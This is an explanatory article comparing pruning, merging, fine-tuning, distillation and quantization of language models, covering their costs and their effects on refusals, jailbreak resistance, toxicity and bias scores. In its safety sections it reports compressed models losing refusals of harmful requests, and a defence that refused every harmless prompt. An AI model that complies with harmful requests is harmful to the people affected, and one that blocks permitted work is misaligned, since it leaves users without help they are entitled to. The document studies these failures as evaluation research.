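# Pruning, merging and fine-tuning as ways to cheaper language models: what each costs in capability and safety

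## What pruning, merging and fine-tuning change in a model, and which costs each one lowers

Pruning, merging and fine-tuning alter an already trained language model. Developers use them, alone or together, to make a model cheaper to run or to avoid paying for a new one. Pruning removes parts of the model or sets them to zero. Merging combines several models into one. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small, chosen set of data. All three also change how the model behaves. It may lose an ability such as arithmetic, or start answering harmful requests that it used to decline, and either can happen without the other.

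### Weights, layers and tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all of the model's computation is multiplication by numbers stored in a file. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and training sets them through a very long series of small corrections.

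The weights form rectangular tables (matrices), and the matrices form layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the repeating unit is a block with an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. When researchers describe removing a layer, they usually mean a whole block. Even small models have many blocks. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, worked with four small models, including Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1.24 billion weights in 16 blocks, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.54 billion in 28.

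A base model, which has had only its first training, can only continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which makes it an aligned model. This second training adjusts the same weights that already store the model's abilities in arithmetic and French. Because no separate set of weights handles refusals, a method that changes weights to save money can accidentally change how the model refuses requests.

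### Four separate costs

A chip running a model needs enough memory to hold the weights. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes. The chip also needs room for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens already processed.

Running a model also requires computation for each token. In an ordinary model, every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so fewer weights mean less arithmetic. The total computation for an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes. A model that reasons at length before replying may write thousands of tokens where another writes a hundred, and halving the computation per token saves nothing if the answers become twice as long.

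The developer must also pay for the chips, time, data and staff needed to produce the cheaper model. This is a one-time cost, so it can be decisive for a service that will give ten thousand answers but hardly matters for one that will give ten billion.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) measured several of these costs side by side on LLaMA-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta. The table covers five versions of the model. Arithmetic means the theoretical number of operations in one pass of text through the model, and latency is the time a request takes.

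| Version of LLaMA-3.1-8B | Size on disk | Arithmetic per pass | Latency | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.96 GB | 1.92 trillion | 955 ms | – |
| Half the weights set to zero, anywhere | 14.96 GB | 1.92 trillion | 938 ms | 41 seconds |
| Two of every four weights set to zero | 14.96 GB | 1.92 trillion | 588 ms | 41 seconds |
| Half the layers removed, then retrained | 8.46 GB | 1.03 trillion | 548 ms | about 140 hours |
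| Weights stored in 4 bits | 5.40 GB | 1.92 trillion | 730 ms | 10 minutes |

Zeroing half the weights, wherever they lie, saved almost nothing in this test. Removing layers lowered every running cost in the table. The 140 hours are an estimate for a cluster of about 256 high-end chips, while the 41 seconds needed 16 gigabytes of chip memory. The test leaves out one of the four costs, answer length, because Von Rad and colleagues fixed the prompt at 1,024 tokens and the answer at 16. This isolates the effect of the hardware but can't show whether a model has become more long-winded. Speed-ups may also differ for a service that writes long answers.

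### What pruning does to the weights

Pruning comes in forms that differ mainly in the pattern of what goes. Take a row of eight weights:

(0.8, −0.1, 0.05, −0.2, 0.9, 0.7, −0.5, 0.4)

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, regardless of their position. If the developer removes the half of the row with the smallest absolute values, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and −0.5 remain. The row still has eight entries, four of which are now zero. A zero stored in the ordinary way takes as much space as any other number, and an ordinary chip still multiplies by it, so the figures in the second line of the table are unchanged.

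The 2:4 pattern zeroes two of every four consecutive weights. Some graphics chips, notably Nvidia's, can skip zeros that come in this regular arrangement. The regularity has a price. In the row above, the first group of four has to keep two weights and so keeps −0.2, while the second group has to lose two and so loses −0.5, which is a larger number. (Practical methods use better scores than size; most of them run a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to see which weights matter.)

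Structured pruning removes whole layers, channels or experts and leaves a smaller, ordinary model that needs no special chip or software. Dhoka and colleagues point out that removing a block also removes its share of the weights, the key-value cache and the computation per token. Removing two of the sixteen blocks in Llama-3.2-1B cuts the block computation by an eighth. It cuts the total weights by slightly less, because the large table that turns tokens into numbers stays. Structured pruning also does more damage, and developers usually have to retrain the model before it is usable. The retraining takes compute, which offsets part of the saving.

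None of these forms sets out to change the number of tokens per answer, though a damaged model may ramble or stop early.

### What merging does, with a merge worked by hand

Merging computes one set of weights from several. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, start from the plain average. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θₙ stand for the complete lists of weights of n models, the merged model is

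θ(merged) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

A weighted average lets some models count for more:

θ(merged) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, where the α's add up to 1

The other common recipe works with changes instead of whole models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it came from. Writing θ₀ for the starting model and τ for the task vector,

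τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each λ is a scaling factor, which the developer chooses by trying values on held-out test data. The λs need not add up to 1.

Three weights are enough to show how this works. Suppose the starting model is (1.0, 2.0, −1.0). Fine-tuning on code turns it into model A, (1.4, 2.0, −1.2), and a separate fine-tuning on medicine turns it into model B, (1.0, 1.6, −0.6). The plain average of A and B, place by place, is

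((1.4 + 1.0)/2, (2.0 + 1.6)/2, (−1.2 − 0.6)/2) = (1.2, 1.8, −0.9)

An average that gives A three quarters of the say is (1.3, 1.9, −1.05). Now for the task vectors. A minus the start is (0.4, 0, −0.2), and B minus the start is (0, −0.4, 0.4). Adding half of each to the starting model gives (1.2, 1.8, −0.9), the plain average again; with two models and both factors at one half, the two recipes are the same sum. With both factors at 1 the result is

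(1.0 + 0.4 + 0, 2.0 + 0 − 0.4, −1.0 − 0.2 + 0.4) = (1.4, 1.6, −0.8)

The first weight now has all of A's change, and the second has all of B's. The two trainings changed the third weight in opposite directions, and the sum is −0.8, a value neither training produced. Researchers call this interference, and much of the work on merging aims to reduce it.

The merged model has three weights, like A and B, so merging two whole models lowers neither memory nor computation per token compared with running one of them. But without merging, a developer who wants both skills would have to host A and B together, at twice the memory, or gather both sets of data and train a combined model. Ilharco and colleagues tested replacing separate image classifiers with a single merged one. Models merged from two specialists kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and the best model merged from all eight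 specialists kept 91.2%. The merge itself takes little computation and no training data, but finding good scaling factors requires test data and repeated evaluation.

Merging reduces a model's size or running cost only in two special cases. Averaging several parts of a single model, such as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, makes it smaller. And if one parent writes much shorter answers than the other, the merged model may also write shorter answers, which lowers the running cost because it generates fewer tokens.

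Models can be merged only if they have the same architecture, because otherwise their weights do not line up. In practice they should also descend from the same starting model, because two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. For example, a copy of model A with its first two units swapped would work identically, but its weights would be (2.0, 1.4, −1.2). Averaging the copy with A gives (1.7, 1.7, −1.2), which matches neither. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model keep their units in the same order.

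They also stay close together, and closeness limits the damage. Song and Zheng give a bound for the plain average of two models, in which loss means prediction error:

loss(average) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, and the last term is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so this distance is small. But the bound applies to error averaged over some body of text. If harmful requests are a tiny part of that text, a merged model can satisfy the bound even if it no longer refuses them.

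### Fine-tuning, LoRA and distillation

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight, but the number of weights stays the same, and so do memory and computation per token. It saves money when a small model tuned for one job replaces a large general one. If an 8-billion-weight model can replace a 70-billion-weight model, memory for the weights and arithmetic per token both fall to about a ninth. If data and training cost $2,000 and each answer becomes half a cent cheaper, the developer breaks even after 400,000 answers. For a job with little traffic, the large model may be cheaper.

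LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, attacks the cost of the training itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learning only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a W₀ with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, a small number. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, W₀ can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights. With r = 4, B and A together have 98,304 weights. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the unaltered model.

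On GPT-3, this reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With r = 4 and corrections to only two kinds of attention matrix, the file that training produced shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions then need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes, since they share one original. Running the model takes no extra computation, because the developer can add BA into W₀ once, giving a model with the same shape and speed as a fully fine-tuned one. The drawback, according to Hu and colleagues, is that once the developer has added a correction into the weights, a server cannot easily handle requests for different specialities in the same batch.

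In merging terms, BA multiplied by a fixed scaling constant is the task vector for that matrix, so developers can merge LoRA corrections as easily as whole models.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Ordinary training tells the model only which token came next in the text. A teacher supplies a probability for every token that could have come next, which is a good deal more to learn from. The standard loss, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, write it, starts from the raw scores z that a model gives to each possible token. A temperature T converts them into probabilities:

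pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher T flattens the probabilities and lets the less likely tokens count for more. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, computed in the same way, training then minimises

Loss = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. If the teacher gives three candidate tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.085. Some studies use a looser form in which the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them. Dhoka and colleagues did this with a pruned model as the student and the original unpruned model as the teacher.

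Distillation starts with a student that is already small, either because it was trained small or because it was pruned. In the costly version in the table above, the makers removed half of the original model's layers and then distilled from the original. The whole process used about 194 billion training tokens.

### Quantization as the yardstick

Quantization keeps every weight but stores each one less precisely. It picks a step size s and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of s, so the file only has to store a small whole number for each weight. With s = 0.1, a weight of 0.83 is stored as the integer 8 and reads back as 0.8. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for weights to roughly a quarter, or somewhat more in practice because some parts stay at higher precision. Von Rad and colleagues quantized LLaMA-3.1-8B in ten minutes with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. The compressed model's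 retention score, meaning its score as a percentage of the original's, was 99.9 on knowledge tests and 81.2 on reasoning tests. Pruning has to beat these results to be the better way to save memory, and they judged quantization the best overall compromise of the methods they tried. But quantization doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, shorten long answers or give a model a skill it lacks. The other methods help most with those problems, and a developer can quantize the result afterwards.

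### What the studies mean by safety

Researchers measure safety in several ways. The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Another is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it declines because they look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers often count refusals automatically. Dhoka and colleagues searched the first 300 characters of each reply for 27 stock refusal phrases. One of them also labelled 240 replies by hand, and the search agreed with 92% of those labels. They did not check whether the replies that complied would be useful to someone with bad intentions.

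A model that resists adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, keeps refusing harmful requests when the user disguises them, for instance by demanding an answer in which digits replace letters. Researchers measure toxicity by giving the model the opening of a text and scoring how abusive its continuation is. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) does this for pruned models with 1,200 openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, and adds a separate test of harmful requests. Bias tests check for stereotyped answers or for answers that change with a person's sex or race. Privacy tests check whether the model discloses personal details, often from an old archive of company emails, and whether it recognises a situation that calls for discretion.

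These measures can move in opposite directions. The simplest trade-off is between refusal and over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), one of the rival defences cut unsafe answers to 0% but refused 100% of harmless prompts. The opposite shift, in which a model refuses fewer prompts of both kinds, is easier to miss in a balanced score, which averages correct refusals and correct compliance. In tests by Dhoka and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After they removed a quarter of its blocks and briefly retrained it on data without safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%. Its balanced score fell only from 0.73 to 0.72, although it had lost nearly half of its refusals of unsafe prompts.

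The more measures a composite score combines, the more it hides, so the separate figures are more useful. After a method called Wanda set half of its weights to zero, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored higher than the original on jailbreak resistance (90.97 against 86.97) but lower on refusing plain misuse (77.85 against 86.97). It also did better on over-refusal, and the safety score that von Rad and colleagues computed from these three parts was 100.67, which suggests almost no change. The jailbreak part is also the least reliable, because the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of a small sample. Their privacy score has a different flaw. Its leakage component averages the refusal rate with two disclosure rates without reversing the disclosure rates, so a model that leaks more can score higher.

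A model can score better on safety tests because it has lost the ability to write or follow instructions. When Ilharco and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, less toxic by training it to get worse at toxic text, its toxic output fell from 4.8% to zero. But its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, which meant it had stopped producing language. Subtracting a task vector for toxicity worked far better, with 0.8% toxic output at a perplexity of 16.9. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Lin and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B in the 2:4 pattern, and its fairness score doubled from 36% to 72% while ethics fell from 81% to 60% and robustness from 72% to 47%. It is unlikely that the model had become fairer. Von Rad and colleagues saw a similar rise on one fairness test and attributed it to poorer instruction-following,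 because the prompts in that test tell the model to prefer one social group over another, and a model that doesn't follow the instruction passes. A sensible precaution is to count coherent refusals, incoherent output and harmful compliance separately, as *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does.

A model's score on a single measure can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change, if the changes cancel out. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work on 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased, while the total bias scores changed by less than 2%.

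Quantization needs the same scrutiny before other methods are compared with it on safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares 51 combinations of model and storage format, with no model larger than about seven billion weights. In nine of them, output quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten percentage points. The largest drop was 68 points, in Llama-3.2-1B under 4-bit GPTQ. Lin and colleagues applied the same method to a model of the same name and size and found that its overall trustworthiness fell by only 2.4 points. They recommend quantization over pruning based on results like this one, but their overall score covers ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, and doesn't test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

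## Setting half the weights to zero in two common models

Zeroing half of a model's weights is the quickest kind of pruning, because it needs no retraining. The damage depends on the model and on how the method picks the weights. It also varies so much between abilities that a test of one is a poor guide to the others.

### How the methods pick weights

Magnitude pruning, the obvious method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Small image classifiers can often lose half their weights this way with little harm, but the same cut makes large language models unusable. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that they could remove only about 10% of the weights from OPT-175B, Meta's 175-billion-weight model, before accuracy suffered. At 50%, the model's perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

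Magnitude pruning ignores the numbers that the weights multiply. In large language models a few inputs to each layer are about a hundred times larger than the rest, so a tiny weight on one of those inputs can matter more than a big weight elsewhere. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built a method called Wanda on this observation. It gives the weight that connects input j to output i the score

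Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j over the calibration data. To get the norm, Wanda squares every value that the input takes, adds the squares and takes the square root. It then removes the lowest-scoring half of each row of the matrix, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

Here is a row of four weights, with calibration data of only two tokens:

| | 1st weight | 2nd weight | 3rd weight | 4th weight |
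|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Input at first token | 12 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Input at second token | 16 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Norm of the input | 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wanda score | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Magnitude pruning removes 0.1 and −0.4. Wanda removes 0.6 and −0.4 and keeps 0.1, the smallest weight in the row. The full row produces 2.96 for the first token and 2.92 for the second, compared with 3.12 and 3.04 after Wanda and 2.40 and 1.80 after magnitude pruning. Wanda's choice also fits the 2:4 pattern, because it removes two of the row's four weights.

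SparseGPT, Frantar and Alistarh's own method, goes a step further and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Suppose an output has two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and the inputs are (2, 1) for one token and (1, 1) for another. The outputs are 1.2 and 0.7. Removing the 0.2 leaves 1.0 and 0.5, a total squared error of 0.08. But the two inputs tend to be large together, so the first weight can take over part of the second one's work. The best new value is

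0.5 + 0.2 × (2×1 + 1×1) / (2² + 1²) = 0.62

which gives outputs of 1.24 and 0.62 and a squared error of 0.008, a tenth of what it was. In general, the error that remains after the best correction for removing weight m is

εₘ = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

where H is a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. SparseGPT removes the weights for which this error is smallest. Wanda's score, once squared, is the error with no correction at all (0.2² × 2 = 0.08 in the example), and Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's formula turns into theirs if one ignores the overlap between inputs.

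The exact correction would be too slow for a whole layer, because each row loses different weights and needs its own calculation. Frantar and Alistarh work through the columns from left to right and correct only the weights further right, so all rows can share one series of calculations. This let them prune OPT-175B in about four hours on a single chip. Wanda is much faster, taking half a second to compute the scores for LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

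SparseGPT's extra work improves perplexity only slightly over Wanda. Setting half of LLaMA-7B's weights to zero raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda, 7.22 with SparseGPT and 17.29 with magnitude pruning. The 2:4 pattern raised it further, to 11.53 with Wanda, 11.00 with SparseGPT and 42.13 with magnitude pruning.

### Faster, but no smaller

Von Rad and colleagues compared these two methods with quantization on more than 40 datasets, using the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares pruning with two 4-bit quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems.

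| Version | Llama: tokens per second | Llama: MMLU | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41,498 | 61.4 | 76.8 | 71.8 | 86.7 |
| Wanda, 50% | 42,337 | 40.6 | 19.5 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 42,440 | 48.3 | 36.9 | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 71,194 | 27.6 | 4.4 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 72,531 | 28.3 | 9.3 | 55.6 | 41.9 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 38,150 | 61.2 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 86.6 |
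| GPTQ, 4-bit | 41,562 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 86.6 |

Unstructured pruning made Llama about 2% faster, while the 2:4 pattern made it 1.7 times as fast. Every pruned version needed 20.39 gigabytes of memory on the chip, the same as the original, whereas the two 4-bit versions needed 10.53.

Pruning can save memory if the software stores only the non-zero weights, plus one bit per position to mark where they belong. With half the weights set to zero and the rest stored at 4 bits each, this averages 3 bits per original weight. Frantar and Alistarh compared OPT-175B compressed this way with a version that kept every weight at 3 bits, and the pruned version had the better perplexity, 8.29 against 8.68. So on a very large model, pruning combined with quantization can work better than quantization alone, if the serving software supports the format.

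The speed-up of 1.7 also depends on the test conditions. Sun and colleagues measured about 1.6 on an older Nvidia chip for single matrix multiplications in the 2:4 pattern, but only 1.24 for LLaMA-7B as a whole, because a model does other work besides multiplying matrices. Von Rad and colleagues used 16-token answers, so most of the time went into processing the prompt, where arithmetic is the bottleneck and skipping zeros helps. Generating a long answer for one user involves much more time fetching weights from memory, which favours quantization. Frantar and Alistarh cite speed-ups of two to five times from GPTQ on very large models for that kind of use, so the table probably understates how much 4-bit storage can speed up a chatbot.

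### What Llama and Qwen lost

Wanda's 2:4 pruning, which provides the extra speed, reduced the share of GSM8K problems Llama solved from 76.8% to 4.4%. The 4-bit versions stayed above 71%. Even without the 2:4 restriction, Wanda lowered the score to 19.5%. SparseGPT's correction helped considerably here, leaving Llama with nearly twice that score. This gap between the methods had barely shown in perplexity.

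Qwen's performance dropped much less. At 50% sparsity, it still solved about three quarters of the GSM8K problems with either method. Its losses were larger on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, where its score fell from 75.6 to 42.6 under Wanda and to 9.2 in the 2:4 pattern.

Von Rad and colleagues summarise such results as retention scores. For a group of N tests,

Retention = (100 / N) × Σ (score of the compressed model / score of the original)

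By this measure, Wanda at 50% kept 83.7% of Llama's knowledge and 40.2% of its reasoning. The paper calls this pattern a knowledge bias, meaning that compression harms factual recall less than multi-step reasoning. The pattern is real, but the formula exaggerates it because most of the knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so a model can score by guessing. On MMLU, guessing yields 25%. Llama's score of 27.6% after 2:4 pruning counts as 45% retention, although only 7% of its margin over guessing is left. The same flaw inflates the reasoning score. Llama's 31% reasoning retention under 2:4 is the average of 6% on GSM8K, 13% on MATH-500 and 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The pruned model scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, which is no better than guessing.

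Scores fell more in other languages than in English. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Wanda at 50% lowered Llama's score from 69.75 to 58.75 in English, from 60.75 to 40.25 in Chinese and from 45.5 to 28.25 in Bengali. Chinese and Bengali lost similar shares of their scores even though far more text is available in Chinese, so the amount of text available in a language does not explain the difference by itself.

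Quantization also reduced math performance, though it did far less damage than pruning. GPTQ cut Llama's MATH-500 score from 30.2 to 19.8, a loss of a third, while its MMLU score did not change. Qwen lost only three points on MATH-500. As with pruning, a developer who tested the 4-bit Llama only on knowledge questions would have missed the damage.

### Model size and calibration data

Larger models tolerate zeros better. With SparseGPT at 50%, the smallest OPT model, with 125 million weights, went from a perplexity of 27.66 to 36.85, while OPT-175B went from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that the largest models simply have weights to spare. Reasoning tests show the same trend but put the safe size higher. These are the GSM8K scores that von Rad and colleagues measured for Qwen-3, a later family that reasons in writing before it answers:

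| Qwen-3 size (billions of weights) | Original | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 41.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| 1.7 | 69.0 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 49.7 | 67.8 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| 8 | 88.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| 14 | 89.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

The table leaves out the 32-billion-parameter model, whose results make little sense. It scored 71.7 before pruning, lower than the 4-billion-parameter model, then 0.8 after pruning with SparseGPT and 72.6 after pruning with Wanda. Unfinished or badly formatted answers seem a likelier cause of these scores than pruning.

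To judge whether pruning saves money, the useful comparison is between a pruned model and a smaller intact one. The 8-billion model with half its weights set to zero did worse than the intact 1.7-billion model, and the pruned 14-billion model did worse than the intact 4-billion one. The smaller models also need less memory and arithmetic. Sun and colleagues had found a milder effect with the first LLaMA family on seven simpler tests. LLaMA-65B with half its weights set to zero averaged 66.7%, compared with 65.4% for the intact 30-billion model, but in ordinary storage it still takes up as much memory as a 65-billion model. In the 2:4 pattern, which does run faster, its average fell to 62.8%, below the smaller model's score.

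Mixture-of-experts models, whose layers hold many sub-networks and use only a few for each token, may be an exception. Pruning Qwen-3-30B-A3B with Wanda raised its perplexity only slightly, from 6.09 to 6.23, while quantizing it with GPTQ raised it to 8.10. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the gap to quantization methods that do not yet suit this design. They also found that pruning's advantage did not carry over to reasoning.

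Some of the loss comes from the calibration data. Wanda and SparseGPT normally use 128 passages from C4, a collection of web pages. Frantar and Alistarh chose generic text so that the calibration data would include nothing from the test tasks. But web pages contain little step-by-step arithmetic, so a weight that matters mainly for arithmetic will get a low score. Von Rad and colleagues replaced the web text with equal numbers of training questions from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After SparseGPT pruning at 50%, Llama then scored 55.0 on GSM8K instead of 36.9, and Qwen scored 59.0 on MATH-500 instead of 43.2. Llama's MMLU score also rose, from 48.3 to 56.9.

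This is a large gain for no extra running cost, though the calibration questions came from the same collections as two of the tests. On GPQA-Diamond, which supplied no calibration questions, Llama rose from 22.2 to 24.75, still about what guessing would score. The improved Llama also remained 18 points behind the ordinary AWQ version on GSM8K. The new sample helped AWQ little and sometimes made it worse. Qwen's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence endings, dropped from 79.6 to 54.7. Neither sample is designed to represent harmful requests, so weights that refusals depend on may also get low scores. Some pruning methods try to protect refusals from this.

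A developer can also retrain after pruning. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-7B pruned in the 2:4 pattern averaged 48.5% on the seven tasks, against 60.0% for the original. Twelve hours of LoRA training on one chip raised the average to 54.5%, and three days of full fine-tuning on four chips raised it to 56.2%. LoRA's correction BA can usually be added into the weight matrix, but here that would fill in the zeros, so the server has to keep the correction separate and compute it every time.

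### A safety score of 100.67

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, an early safety comparison of quantization and pruning, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that 4-bit quantization kept a model's trustworthiness but pruning half the weights significantly degraded it. They tested Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, each with 13 billion weights, on eight measures, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and resistance to misleading examples.

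The newer figures for Llama-3.1-8B look like a reversal. The score of 100.67 that von Rad and colleagues give it after Wanda at 50% compares with only 84.42 for the GPTQ version. It is the average of three retention ratios, for jailbreaks, over-refusal (where a higher number means fewer needless refusals) and misuse:

(100 / 3) × (90.97/86.97 + 61.50/57.00 + 77.85/86.97) = (100 / 3) × (1.046 + 1.079 + 0.895) = 100.67

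The last ratio is worrying because Llama failed to refuse 13% of misuse requests before pruning and 22% after. In the safety score, gains on the other two tests cancel out this loss. The formula also weights the tests unevenly. Because the original model scored only 57 on over-refusal, a point gained there counts one and a half times as much as a point lost on misuse. With the 2:4 pattern, misuse refusals fell to 59.54%, leaving 40% of requests unrefused, but the safety score was still 95.70.

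The jailbreak judge's 61.5% agreement with human labels comes from only 13 replies, so the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 82%. The judge, a small classifier, marked some refusals as harmful when the model wrote them with digits in place of letters, and marked some harmful answers as safe when they lacked punctuation. Von Rad and colleagues argue that these errors affect comparisons between models less, since the same judge scored them all. But the errors could still distort comparisons if the models write differently, and a heavily pruned model may well drop punctuation or garble words without any jailbreak.

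The scores themselves also look odd. Three of the four pruned versions of Llama have the same jailbreak score, 90.97. Wanda and SparseGPT also have matching scores on Qwen, 35.00 at 50% and 81.94 in the 2:4 pattern. Some values appear in both the jailbreak and misuse columns, even though the two columns come from different sets of prompts. The jailbreak set has 1,300 prompts, and no whole number out of 1,300 gives 90.97%; 1,182 refusals would be 90.92% and 1,183 would be 91.00%. A copying error would explain all this, and a more complex scoring method might too. Until someone finds the cause, the jailbreak column is a poor basis for ranking methods.

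The ranking does depend on it. The last column of this table averages only the over-refusal and misuse ratios:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | Over-refusal | Misuse refused | Published safety score | Score without jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.97 | 57.0 | 86.97 | 100 | 100 |
| Wanda, 50% | 90.97 | 61.5 | 77.85 | 100.67 | 98.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 87.14 | 63.0 | 80.07 | 100.93 | 101.3 |
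| Wanda, 2:4 | 90.97 | 65.0 | 59.54 | 95.70 | 91.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 90.97 | 65.0 | 68.31 | 99.06 | 96.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 77.85 | 59.5 | 87.14 | 98.03 | 102.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 37.00 | 62.0 | 88.67 | 84.42 | 105.4 |

GPTQ moves from last place to first. On misuse alone, both 4-bit versions refused as much as the original, and all four pruned versions refused less. That agrees with what Hong and colleagues found two years earlier.

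The same problem affects the study's best-known claim, that retained performance does not predict safety. Von Rad and colleagues ranked 17 combinations of model and method by performance and by safety score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.04. Performance's correlations with truthfulness, robustness and ethics were between 0.73 and 0.90. Averaging their four performance scores (knowledge, languages, reasoning and instruction-following) reproduces the −0.04. Replacing only the composite safety score with retained misuse refusals gives +0.83, which means that in these data, models that lost more ability generally also lost more of their refusals.

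Even so, a correlation of 0.83 leaves room for large exceptions. Llama with half its weights set to zero by Wanda had an average performance of 66.2 and refused 77.85% of misuse requests. A version of Llama that Nvidia had cut down and retrained had nearly the same average performance, 66.6, but refused 35.60%. Some of Kadadekar's quantized models also kept their output quality while their refusals fell sharply. So the advice to test refusals directly is still sound, although the −0.04 figure is weak evidence for it.

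Some of the lost refusals may matter little, because a model that solves 4% of grade-school problems is unlikely to give reliable instructions for anything difficult. Incoherence can also make a pruned model look safer, as it did with GPT-2 Large. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) pruned Llama 2 and its fine-tuned relative Tülu 2 by up to 60% and used classifiers to score their text for toxicity. After heavy magnitude pruning, the toxicity of Llama-2-13B dropped almost to zero because the output was no longer language. The improvement disappeared when the models had to choose between answers instead of writing freely. On questions whose text already contained the answer, models pruned by the better methods got fewer right and chose the stereotyped answer more often.

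### Bias and knowledge behind steady averages

Lin and colleagues base their advice against pruning on the same Llama and Qwen models and on Google's Gemma-1.1-7B. Their overall averages understate the case against pruning. Llama's average falls only from 59.5% to 55.3% under Wanda's 2:4 pruning, because its fairness score implausibly doubles. Without fairness, the average of ethics, privacy and robustness drops from 67.4% to 49.7%. The fairness score is erratic even in uncompressed models, with Qwen2.5-1.5B getting 71.8% and Qwen2.5-3B getting 30.0%.

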